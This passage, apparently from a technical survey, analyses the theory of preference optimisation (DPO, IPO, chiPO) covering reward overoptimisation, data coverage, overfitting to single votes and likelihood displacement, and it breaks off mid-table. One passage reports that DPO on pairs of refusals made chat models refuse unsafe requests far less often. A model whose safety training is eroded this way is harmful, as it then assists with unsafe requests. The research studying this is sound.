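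Suppose the overestimated response has a true reward of 0, every other response has a reward of 1, and β = 1.

| n | Reference probability of the bad response | Mean squared reward error | How often the trained policy writes it | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The error falls by a factor of four, yet the policy goes from writing the bad response about half the time to writing it almost always. This happens because the policy depends on the exponential of the reward, which grows too fast for the response's rarity to offset.

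Exact realizability doesn't prevent this. A reward class that contains r* can also contain this bad reward function, which may fit a finite dataset better than r* does. Suppose n = 10 and annotators label 5,000 pairs. There is a 37% chance that exactly one pair includes the bad response and, if so, a 27% chance that the bad response wins. So in about one dataset in ten, it wins its only comparison, and the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated reward goes to infinity. The failure disappears only if the population loss also reaches its exact minimum and comparisons connect all the responses. In that case, the learned reward equals r* up to a constant, and the regret is zero.

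### Competing with one covered policy

Offline reinforcement learning deals with this problem through pessimism. The algorithm gives each policy a score L(π) that is never above its true value and picks the policy with the highest score. The true value of the chosen policy is at least its score, which is at least L(π*), the score of the optimal policy. Its regret is therefore at most the true value of π* minus L(π*), so the bound depends only on the uncertainty about π*.

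*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used pessimism to compete with any target policy that the data cover, although Song and colleagues point out that the algorithm is computationally intractable. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives guarantees with and without pessimism. Simply maximising the learned reward requires all-policy coverage, while pessimism needs coverage of only the optimal policy but is harder to implement.

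Huang and colleagues found a way to build pessimism into a loss almost as simple as DPO's. They measure coverage by the average ratio instead of the maximum:

C₁(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

Suppose the learned reward has mean squared error ε on responses from the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most √(C₁(π)ε), which is never more than βC₁(π) + ε/(4β). Subtracting βC₁(π) from the estimated reward therefore gives a lower bound on the true one, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. The regret against any policy with coefficient C₁ is then at most

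√(C₁ε) + βC₁ + ε/(4β),

or 2√(C₁ε) with the best choice of β. C₁ is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence from the reference, so a chi-squared penalty has exactly the right form.

This penalty can give some responses zero probability, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy as DPO does. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty as well. Under the combined penalty, the true reward equals βφ(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with φ and clips the resulting reward differences.

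Suppose a very rare response has a reward 1 higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, the optimum with only a KL penalty multiplies its probability by about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the factor is 8.8.

The guarantee for χPO requires policy realizability for the combined penalty and the β in use. It also requires Bradley-Terry preferences, training pairs drawn from the reference, and implicit reward differences of at most V. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the regret against a policy with coefficient C₁ is then at most of order

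V exp(2R) √(C₁ log|Π|/n),

where true rewards lie between 0 and R, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The comparison policy itself need not be in the class. The factor exp(2R) is 7.4 when R = 1 but about 22,000 when R = 5.

Huang and colleagues construct an example in which no choice of β achieves this rate with only a KL penalty. If β is small, a rare response that wins by luck can end up with most of the policy's probability, as in the table above. A response with probability around 1/n may appear just once in n comparisons, and the KL optimum can multiply its probability by exp(1/β), which offsets its rarity once β falls to the order of 1/log n. If β is larger than that, the penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference. Even with the best β, DPO's regret shrinks only as 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO, so halving DPO's regret requires squaring the number of comparisons.

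Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarisation, measuring how often each one's summaries won. These are four of their six settings.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO do not clearly differ at the usual setting (first row). With a weaker penalty or longer training, DPO collapses while χPO stays near 50%. The theorem covers χPO's exact optimum on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't explain why quality falls with more passes over the same data. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward.

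The requirement that pairs come from the reference matters because many developers use existing datasets of other models' responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that when this requirement isn't met, χPO with β up to 1/3 can fail in the same way as DPO and IPO. For every dataset size, there is a problem with three responses in which each method has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of a possible reward of 1. More than half of the sampled responses are optimal, but one lucky win for a rarely sampled bad response outweighs them. The learned policy stays close to the initial one throughout, so a small divergence between them doesn't imply good coverage by the data.

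*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by splitting the dataset into separate parts and training a DPO-style policy on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction for the arbitrary constant in each policy's rewards. Suppose two policies give responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Without the correction, the minimums are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), which rescale to (0.71, 0.14, 0.14). C gets only 0.14, despite the second policy's 0.4, because the first policy gives it 0.1.

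Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible texts, so Barla and colleagues sample a response from one policy and accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns to it, divided by the probability under the sampled policy. Sampling takes longer the more the policies differ. They prove a single-policy guarantee, but only for the tabular setting, with finitely many prompts and responses, where realizability holds automatically. Their evidence for language models is empirical. The method consistently beat DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

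### A benchmark for offline methods

Pessimistic guarantees compare the trained policy with any policy that the data cover. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) instead look for a single policy that DPO, IPO and similar methods can reasonably be expected to approach. They rule out the Nash policy because earlier work showed that offline losses can't reach it in general.

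Agarwal and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that some policy in the class has implicit reward differences that minimise the expected loss on every pair of responses separately. This policy is their benchmark. The assumption is stronger than being well-specified on the data because it also covers pairs that annotators never see. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark is the KL-regularised optimum. IPO has no benchmark in the running example, even if the policy may be any distribution, because the best differences for two of the three pairs don't sum to the best difference for the third. Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which realizability holds only approximately.

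The theorem bounds the KL divergence from the benchmark π* to the trained policy by

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + exp(R) Cε/(2c).

Here ε is the trained policy's excess loss relative to the benchmark, and c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. C compares errors on the benchmark's responses with errors on the data, so the explicit coverage assumption concerns only the benchmark policy. But R must be at least four times the magnitude of any log-probability in the class. With 10^470 possible responses, exp(R) is at least 10^1880, so the last term is useful only if the fit is almost exact or the set of responses is much smaller.

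The constant c matters more in practice. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the logistic loss becomes nearly flat at large reward differences, which weakens the bound. Agarwal and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO in a summarisation experiment, as this difference in curvature predicts. However, the theorem gives IPO an advantage only where a benchmark exists, and under a squared loss, a benchmark exists only if we assume a less realistic model of preferences.

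### Fresh data in each round

Many algorithms collect new comparisons between the current policy's responses. In the example where the only comparisons are A-B and C-D, this would connect the graph. If the policy writes A or B 10% of the time, 18% of sampled pairs compare one of them with C or D. If it writes A or B once in a million responses, only about two pairs in a million do. New comparisons can therefore correct a policy only if it still writes the responses that would reveal its mistake.

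Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that the process can work very well once it gets started. They study DPO with linear features, where each round trains on a new batch sampled from the latest policy. If the first batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to π*, so its responses cover π* better and the next batch is more informative. Let C be a coefficient for how well the policies in the class cover π*, R the size of the parameter range, and ε the target error in the parameters. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons needed is:

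- offline, C/ε²;
- with fresh batches, the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε).

With C = 1,000,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100 million comparisons offline and about 4.6 million with fresh batches. When coverage is poor, offline training needs more extra comparisons for every increase in precision, whereas training with fresh batches needs them mostly at the start.

But each batch still needs about C comparisons, and C can be exponentially large. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can be slow to improve if it collects only one new pair per round. Even with just two possible responses, some reference policies give it a constant probability of remaining at least 1/8 below the best objective value for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. This happens because the reference policy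 produces the better response so rarely that annotators may never see it.

Xie and colleagues therefore add a term to the DPO loss that discourages the policy from repeating responses typical of the reference. They prove that this finds a near-optimal policy even if the reference has poor coverage, provided the problem is not too hard to explore. Reversing the sign of the term gives an offline method, but Huang and colleagues show that this method has no single-policy guarantee for general policy classes. Kim and colleagues instead draw half of each batch from a fixed design chosen to cover all the features, and two rounds are then enough. Computing the design requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which would be impractical for ordinary text.

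The choice of reference also matters when training runs over several rounds. Some methods use each round's policy as the reference for the next. Kim and colleagues point out that if training solves every round perfectly, K rounds have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the running example, ten rounds at β = 1 would give A a probability of 99.9%. iREPO avoids this by keeping the original reference throughout.

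Kim and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the policy class contains π* and that labels follow the true preferences exactly. If the class does not contain π*, DPO can fail even when the reference covers every response, as in the one-parameter example from the previous section. If a language model supplies the labels, repeated rounds bring the policy closer to that model's preferences, including any mistakes it makes about responses people have never judged.

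## When the training loss goes to zero on a finite set of labels

Even on pairs that annotators did compare, a model can fit the labels perfectly but still misrepresent the population's preferences. In the running example, two thirds of the population prefer A to B, and the noise floor of the DPO loss on that pair is 0.637. If an engineer asks only one person, who picks A, the data contain no preference for B, and the training loss falls towards zero as u, A's implicit reward minus B's, grows.

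### Fitting a single vote

The table follows a policy as it fits this one vote, starting from a uniform reference.

| Training loss | Implied probability that A beats B | Population loss | Odds of A to B, β = 1 | Odds of A to B, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (start) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.405 | 0.67 | 0.637 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.851 | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.543 | 99.5 | 1.58 |
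| 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.303 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

The population loss is lowest in the second row. After that, any further drop in the training loss raises the population loss. A larger β slows the change in the odds, but they still go to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. The DPO minimiser therefore gives B zero probability whatever β is. If the annotator prefers B, as a third of the population does, the minimiser gives A zero probability instead.

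Azar and colleagues use this argument to explain why DPO overfits, since the KL penalty weakens as the observed preferences approach certainty. They note that a response preferred by 80% of people can easily win every vote in a small sample. Votes on A against C are unanimous 52% of the time with three votes and 33% of the time with five. They also note that a response that never wins a comparison ends up with zero probability. Such responses must be common when there are many possible responses and few labels.

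Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less prone to the problem because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. The second stage of RLHF does not itself prevent the problem, because it has the same optimum as DPO for the same reward differences.

IPO avoids the infinite odds by setting a finite target, u = 1/2. If A and B are the only responses and A wins the single vote, the IPO minimiser produces A 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so β still controls the distance from the reference. The fixed target limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't prevent it, because IPO still fits the vote as if A would always win. Reaching u = 1/2 reduces the training loss to zero but raises the population loss from 0.250 to 0.333.

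The target can also make extra evidence for a preference weaken it, as Fisch and colleagues show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO sets the difference between A and C to 1. Adding a vote for A over C reduces that difference to 2/3, because IPO's target is for every winner to lead by exactly 1/2.

### When votes on different pairs average out

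These calculations assume that the model can fit each pair separately. Suppose a dataset has 900 prompts, each with a pair like A and B and a single vote, and about 600 votes go to the response like A. If the network has to give all 900 pairs the same u, the training loss is lowest near u = log 2, which is the correct value for the population. If it can fit each prompt's vote separately, it can bring the training loss close to zero by predicting every vote with near certainty, which is wrong for all 900 pairs. The more flexible model class therefore has a lower training loss but a higher population loss.

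Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for a case where votes do average out. The prompts' embeddings (the vectors the network computes from them) form two clusters on a sphere. Of two possible responses, one is correct for the first cluster and the other for the second. Each of the N training labels is wrong with probability ε. They also cover labels that are uncertain because the two rewards are close. They measure risk as how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the two responses to a new prompt in the wrong order.

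If the clusters are far enough apart and ε is below 1/2 by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N/N), then with high probability the risk is at most

c exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where d is the dimension of the embeddings, γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and c is a constant. With d = 512, the exponential factor is about 10^−15 at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where the bound says almost nothing. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). An error rate of 1/3, which is what a 2-to-1 split amounts to if one treats the majority as correct, therefore requires about nine times as many labels as clean data.

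The theorem covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, but only for a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it doesn't apply to a policy whose training loss has reached zero. It also guarantees only that the policy orders the responses correctly. For example, a policy that implied a 99% preference where the population splits 2 to 1 would have zero risk.

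Im and Li tested the prediction by flipping labels in datasets of statements that express particular attitudes, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. When Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings separated the two kinds of statement well, test accuracy stayed high under more noise. When the separation was poor, accuracy soon fell almost linearly towards 50% as noise increased. This was true of all three losses, even when training updated the whole network. The tasks are much simpler than judging open-ended answers, where a network may have no clean clusters to average over.

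### Probability on responses nobody labelled

Fisch and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which votes never average out. Every response has its own parameter and appears in only one labelled pair. All the differences u can then go to infinity together. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any β, the minimisers of the DPO training loss are exactly the policies that give all their probability to responses that never lost, with some probability left for every winner. (Strictly, the loss only approaches its lowest value, so these policies are limits.)

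A policy can have a training loss near zero and still give the winning responses arbitrarily little probability. Suppose A beats B and no comparison includes a third response, E. With a uniform reference and β = 1, a policy that writes A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1% of the time has a training loss of 0.001. So does a policy that writes A 0.1% of the time, B 0.0001% of the time and E otherwise. If the policy were fitted to the population's preferences instead, probability could still move to E because E is never compared, but the ratio of A to B would be fixed.

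The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may not find the bad ones. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the effect of one gradient step when responses don't influence one another. A response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the policy implies. A won its only comparison, so it becomes more likely. The winner also became more likely when Kim and colleagues trained a language model on a single pair. But when they used many pairs, many winners became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

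Fisch and colleagues show how shared parameters can cause this, using a model that picks each word independently of the others. In a small version, texts have two letters, each *a*, *b* or *c*, and all nine texts are equally likely before training. Annotators prefer "ab" to "ac". The two texts differ only in their second letter, so training raises the score of *b*, lowers that of *c* and does not change that of *a*. With β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

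| Training loss | "ab" (preferred) | "ac" (rejected) | "bb" (never labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (start) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 |
| 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 |
| 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.987 |

The preferred text becomes more likely at first, then loses nearly all its probability to a text that repeats whatever distinguished the preferred text from the rejected one. More votes wouldn't always prevent this. At β = 0.1, a policy that matches a 2-to-1 vote split on this pair must write "ab" 1,024 times as often as "ac", and in this model it then writes "ab" only 3% of the time.

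### Likelihood displacement in language models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preferred responses become less likely even as the loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-probabilities. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected response's falls by 20, u rises by 10β. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

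In the simplest experiment, each model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. Each model was first fine-tuned on the preferred word, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before DPO and its lowest value during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
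|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed (variants of "yes" gained) |

Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it produce "Yes". The model scores each word by multiplying a vector for the word with a vector for the context. Razin and colleagues prove that training on one pair raises a word's log-probability in proportion to how well its vector aligns with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar meanings, what their vectors share cancels, and the difference can align with a word that means something else, such as "Yes".

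One number per word is enough to show the effect. In this example, "Never" has the value −2, "No" has −1 and "Yes" has +1. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the context towards positive values. If the model starts at 90% "No", 9% "Never" and 1% "Yes", a move of 3 units raises the odds of "No" over "Never" from 10 to about 200, as intended. But it also raises the probability of "Yes" from 1% to 82% and lowers that of "No" from 90% to 18%.

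For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

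The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead.

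Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there. They also observed displacement with IPO in the one-word experiments, so a finite target for u isn't enough to prevent it.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty in the RLHF objective covers only the responses in the dataset. For each response, the penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the policy's probability divided by the reference's. This is negative for t below 1 and lowest at t = 1/e. Under the restricted penalty, if some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, every optimal policy gives the labelled responses at most 37% of their reference probability.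 The same loss is consistent with the ordinary RLHF optimum, so the result shows only that the loss permits displacement. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1, and report less displacement with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and performance competitive with DPO.

### How well trained models rank responses

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of public models, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. It was below 60% on most of the common datasets they tried. If training had fitted every label, one might expect 100%. On one dataset with several votes per pair, they also compared the models' accuracy with the idealized ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained policy, for a range of β values.

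| Model | Ranking accuracy | Perfect training (median) | Accuracy adjusted for length | Perfect training, adjusted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures fall below 50% at least partly because preferred responses tend to be longer and therefore less probable. The figures for perfect training are probably too high because they are based on treating a unanimous vote from a small panel as near-certainty, the same mistake that makes DPO overfit.

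Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on dialogue data. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

Even a perfect fit to the population's preferences can leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours it by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair's label falls below −log σ(βc), which is 0.31 for c = 10 and β = 0.1. If the population splits 2 to 1 on the pair, the best fit has a loss of 0.405 on the majority's label, so the model would have to overfit to rank the pair correctly.

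Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better responses either. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, its win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but once its weights had moved far enough from the reference model's, the win rate fell while the accuracy kept rising.

Later results are higher on some data. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO and found ranking accuracies of 65% to 82% on pairs like those in the training data. These figures aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because the datasets differ and a reward model labelled the training pairs for half of the models. The same DPO models averaged only 53% to 56% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell substance from style. They ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when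 it had the worse style. Deng and colleagues' own method, which gives misranked pairs a larger target, reached 77% to 84% on pairs like those in the training data, but only 56% to 59% on RM-Bench. In October 2026, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* reported that every method it tested on ranked lists of responses improved the correlation between the model's ranking and the desired one.

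### Narrowing the gap between training and population loss

Asking more people about each pair raises the lowest possible training loss towards the noise floor. The table shows this for A and B, assuming the policy can fit every pair separately.

| Votes per pair | Lowest training loss, on average | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
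| Unlimited | 0.64 | 0 |

Collecting nine votes on a pair removes most of the gap but costs as much as collecting one vote on each of nine pairs. Where votes on similar pairs average out, the extra pairs may be more useful. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of datasets either had one annotator per pair or published only the aggregate result.

Soft labels replace the certainty in a single vote with a probability such as 90%, which gives the DPO loss a finite minimum at u = log 9. The right probability is hard to choose. A second annotator drawn from the example's population agrees with the first on A and B only 5/9 of the time, so the best soft label for a lone vote is 56%. This label lowers the expected population loss only from 0.693 to 0.687, because one vote contains little information. At 90%, the population loss is 0.84 when the vote goes to A and higher still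 when it goes to B. A fixed soft label can't recover how divided people are on a particular pair.

Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, which gives each pair its own soft target. The policy then fits u to the difference in reward scores by least squares, as in iREPO, so the training loss can reach zero at finite odds. If the scores are finite and the pairs cover every possible response, the best policy is the RLHF optimum for that reward model. Whether that policy matches the population depends on the reward model, which could also memorise single votes, but engineers can regularise it separately and use several reward models. Fisch and colleagues also add a penalty that grows when the policy gives low probability to responses the reference often generates, which directly discourages moving all the probability to unlabelled texts.

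They tested these ideas on summarisation data, varying how often the longer summary won. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, contrary to the scoring reward model's preferences, every method that learned from reward models beat DPO and IPO. On ordinary dialogue data the difference was small, with an ensemble of reward models winning 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and losing 46.9%. The experiment therefore supports distillation mainly as protection against skewed data.

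Early stopping halts training before the policy reaches the minimiser, but doesn't change the minimiser itself. The loss on held-out votes estimates the population loss, so an engineer can compare it with the training loss and stop when the held-out loss begins to rise. But the same stopping point applies to every pair. Fisch and colleagues point out that pairs with similar responses degenerate sooner, so stopping early enough for them may leave other pairs underfitted.

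Extra votes, soft labels and finite targets all act on u, the difference between the two responses, and do not constrain their combined probability. Preventing displacement requires acting on the probabilities themselves. One option, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) calls DPO+NLL, is to add the ordinary next-word training loss on preferred responses. Another, DPO-Positive, penalises the policy when a preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO-Positive as a remedy for displacement between responses that differ only slightly. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the next-word loss prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates further.

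## What a small but nonzero excess loss guarantees

No real training run brings the excess loss exactly to zero, so a guarantee about real models has to start from an excess that is merely small. DPO's excess loss is the average divergence KL(p‖q) between the population preference p on a pair and the policy's implied probability q. Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a distance:

|p − q| ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

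An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. If ε is the excess loss, then

E|p − q| ≤ √(ε/2).

If the excess loss is 0.01 nats, the average total variation distance from P* is at most 0.071. This bound holds without a Bradley-Terry assumption or any condition on the policy class. It can also be almost exact. For the three-group cycle, the bound is 0.168 and the best fit is off by 1/6 on every pair. Because the bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, guaranteeing an average distance of at most 0.01 requires an excess of at most 0.0002 nats.

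Engineers can't calculate the excess loss ε from a loss curve without knowing the noise floor, which is the average entropy of the labels. In the running example the floor is 0.59, so a held-out loss of 0.60 means an excess of 0.01. If the floor were 0.50, the same loss would mean an excess of 0.10.

### Near-ties, rare pairs and rewards

Some pairs can have large errors even when the average error is small. The same inequality implies that at most a fraction ε/(2t²) of pairs have an error of t or more. With ε = 0.01, up to 12.5% of pairs could be off by 0.2 or more, and up to 2% by 0.5 or more.

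The bound also only weakly constrains how the policy ranks responses. If the policy's implicit reward ranks a pair in the wrong order, the implied probability of the majority's choice is at most 1/2, so the excess loss on that pair is at least KL(p‖1/2).

| Majority's share | Least excess from a wrong order | Most pairs that could be in the wrong order at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | all |
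| 55% | 0.005 | all |
| 60% | 0.020 | 50% |
| 67% | 0.057 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.193 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.495 | 2% |

The guarantee for pairs from another source depends on how well the training data cover them. If that source generates each pair at most C times as often as the training data do, the average distance between the implied and true preference probabilities on its pairs is at most √(Cε/2). For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.71, which is useless because a policy that implied 1/2 for every pair would never be off by more than 0.5. There is no bound for pairs that the training data never include.

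Small errors in probability can also be large errors in reward, because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. Suppose 99% of people prefer one response and the policy implies 98%. The excess loss on that pair is only 0.003 nats. But the implied preference odds are 49 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two responses is wrong by a factor of (99/49)^10, or about 1,100.

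Together, these steps give a guarantee about the responses a policy generates. Suppose the true and implicit reward differences never exceed 1, so that the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197. With an excess loss of ε = 0.01 nats, the mean squared error in reward differences is then at most 0.01/(2 × 0.197²), or 0.13. If both concentrability coefficients equal 10, Song and colleagues' regret bound is then 3.6, which is more than the whole range of the reward. To reduce the bound to 0.1, the excess loss would have to be about 0.000008 nats.

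### Excess over the best member of the class

The calculations above measure excess from the noise floor. Mohri and Zhong measure it from the lowest loss that a particular class H can reach, and ask whether a policy close to that value must rank responses correctly. Their ranking error R is the probability that the implicit reward orders a pair against the annotator's label. An H-consistency bound has the form

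R(h) − R*(H) + M_R(H) ≤ Γ(L(h) − L*(H) + M_L(H)),

where L is the population loss of a member h, the starred terms are the lowest values in the class, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0.

M_R and M_L are the minimizability gaps for the ranking error and the loss. They arise when no single reward function in the class is best on every pair. Mohri and Zhong prove that the gap for the logistic loss is zero if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the class contains r*, because r* is then the best choice on every pair.

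They describe the minimizability gap as the approximation error that comes from restricting the class, but it is only part of that error. In the limited class from earlier, every policy gives B and C equal probability, and the best policy has an excess loss of 0.027 nats over the three pairs. Of this, 0.019 nats arises because no policy in the class can fit B against C, even when that pair is considered alone. The minimizability gap is the remaining 0.008 nats, which comes from conflict between the other two pairs. If annotators compared only B with C, the gap would be zero, but the class would still be misspecified.

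Their negative theorem relies on that blind spot. It concerns classes that are "equicontinuous", meaning that for any positive number there is a pair of responses whose scores no member separates by more than that number. The motivating case is near-synonyms. If the class also contains a constant score, and some member can rank any given pair correctly, then Γ must be at least 1 everywhere. The bound is then uninformative, because a ranking error can't exceed 1.

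The proof uses a single pair on which everyone agrees. Suppose no member of the class can give the two responses scores that differ by more than 0.01. A constant score has a logistic loss of 0.693 nats, and the lowest loss in the class is 0.688. The constant score's loss is therefore within 0.005 nats of the lowest, yet under the paper's rule for ties it ranks the pair wrongly every time.

Mohri and Zhong's abstract goes further and states that ranking error can stay arbitrarily high even when training minimises the loss to zero. This is false for the logistic loss. A misranked pair has u ≤ 0 and so a loss of at least log 2, which means that

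R ≤ L/log 2.

A loss of 0.07 allows a ranking error of at most about 10%, and a loss of zero allows none. The paper's general inequality reduces to this bound when the margin is zero, and another of its theorems shows that a vanishing DPO loss guarantees correct ranking on a finite set of consistent, unanimous labels. In the proof of the negative theorem, the loss never falls below 0.688, so the theorem shows that being close to the best member of a class guarantees little when that member is poor.

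The inequality R ≤ L/log 2 is useful only when labels are nearly unanimous. At the running example's noise floor, a loss of 0.591, it gives an upper bound of 85% on the ranking error, but the actual error is 29%.

Language models also probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. If length is limited, there are finitely many prompts and responses. If the class can rank every pair correctly, it can separate the scores in each pair by some positive amount. The smallest of these finitely many amounts is positive, so the class isn't equicontinuous. A class also can't be equicontinuous if its scores can be scaled up without limit, as Mohri and Zhong elsewhere assume for language models. The theorem is more useful as a warning about models with a narrow range of scores, such as those in which training changes only a small adapter.

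### Margins and SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to subtract a margin γ > 0 inside the loss, which becomes log(1 + e^(γ − u)) for a labelled pair. A policy then has to separate the winner from the loser by about γ before its loss becomes small. Their bound for this loss contains the two minimizability gaps and a "margin approximation gap", but most of the terms cancel, leaving

R ≤ (average shifted loss)/log(1 + e^γ).

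This also holds at γ = 0, so it doesn't establish their claim that a margin is necessary. A margin also doesn't help on the pair that the class can barely separate. With γ = 1, the bound allows even the best member of the class a ranking error of 99.4%, compared with 99.3% without a margin. A margin does tighten the bound where people disagree. On a pair where people split 2 to 1, the best possible ranking error is 33%. The lowest value of the bound for that pair is 92% without a margin and approaches 67% as the margin grows.

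The drawback is that the minimum of the loss no longer matches P*. For the same pair, the minimum with γ = 1 implies a 77% preference for the response that 67% of people prefer.

A fixed margin also requires the same separation between near-synonyms as between very different answers. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), whose margin is proportional to a distance between the two responses, such as the cosine distance between their embeddings. Over five runs, they compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses one fixed margin and no reference policy. All figures are percentages of test pairs.

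| Model and measure | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ranking accuracy on dissimilar pairs | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, on similar pairs | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
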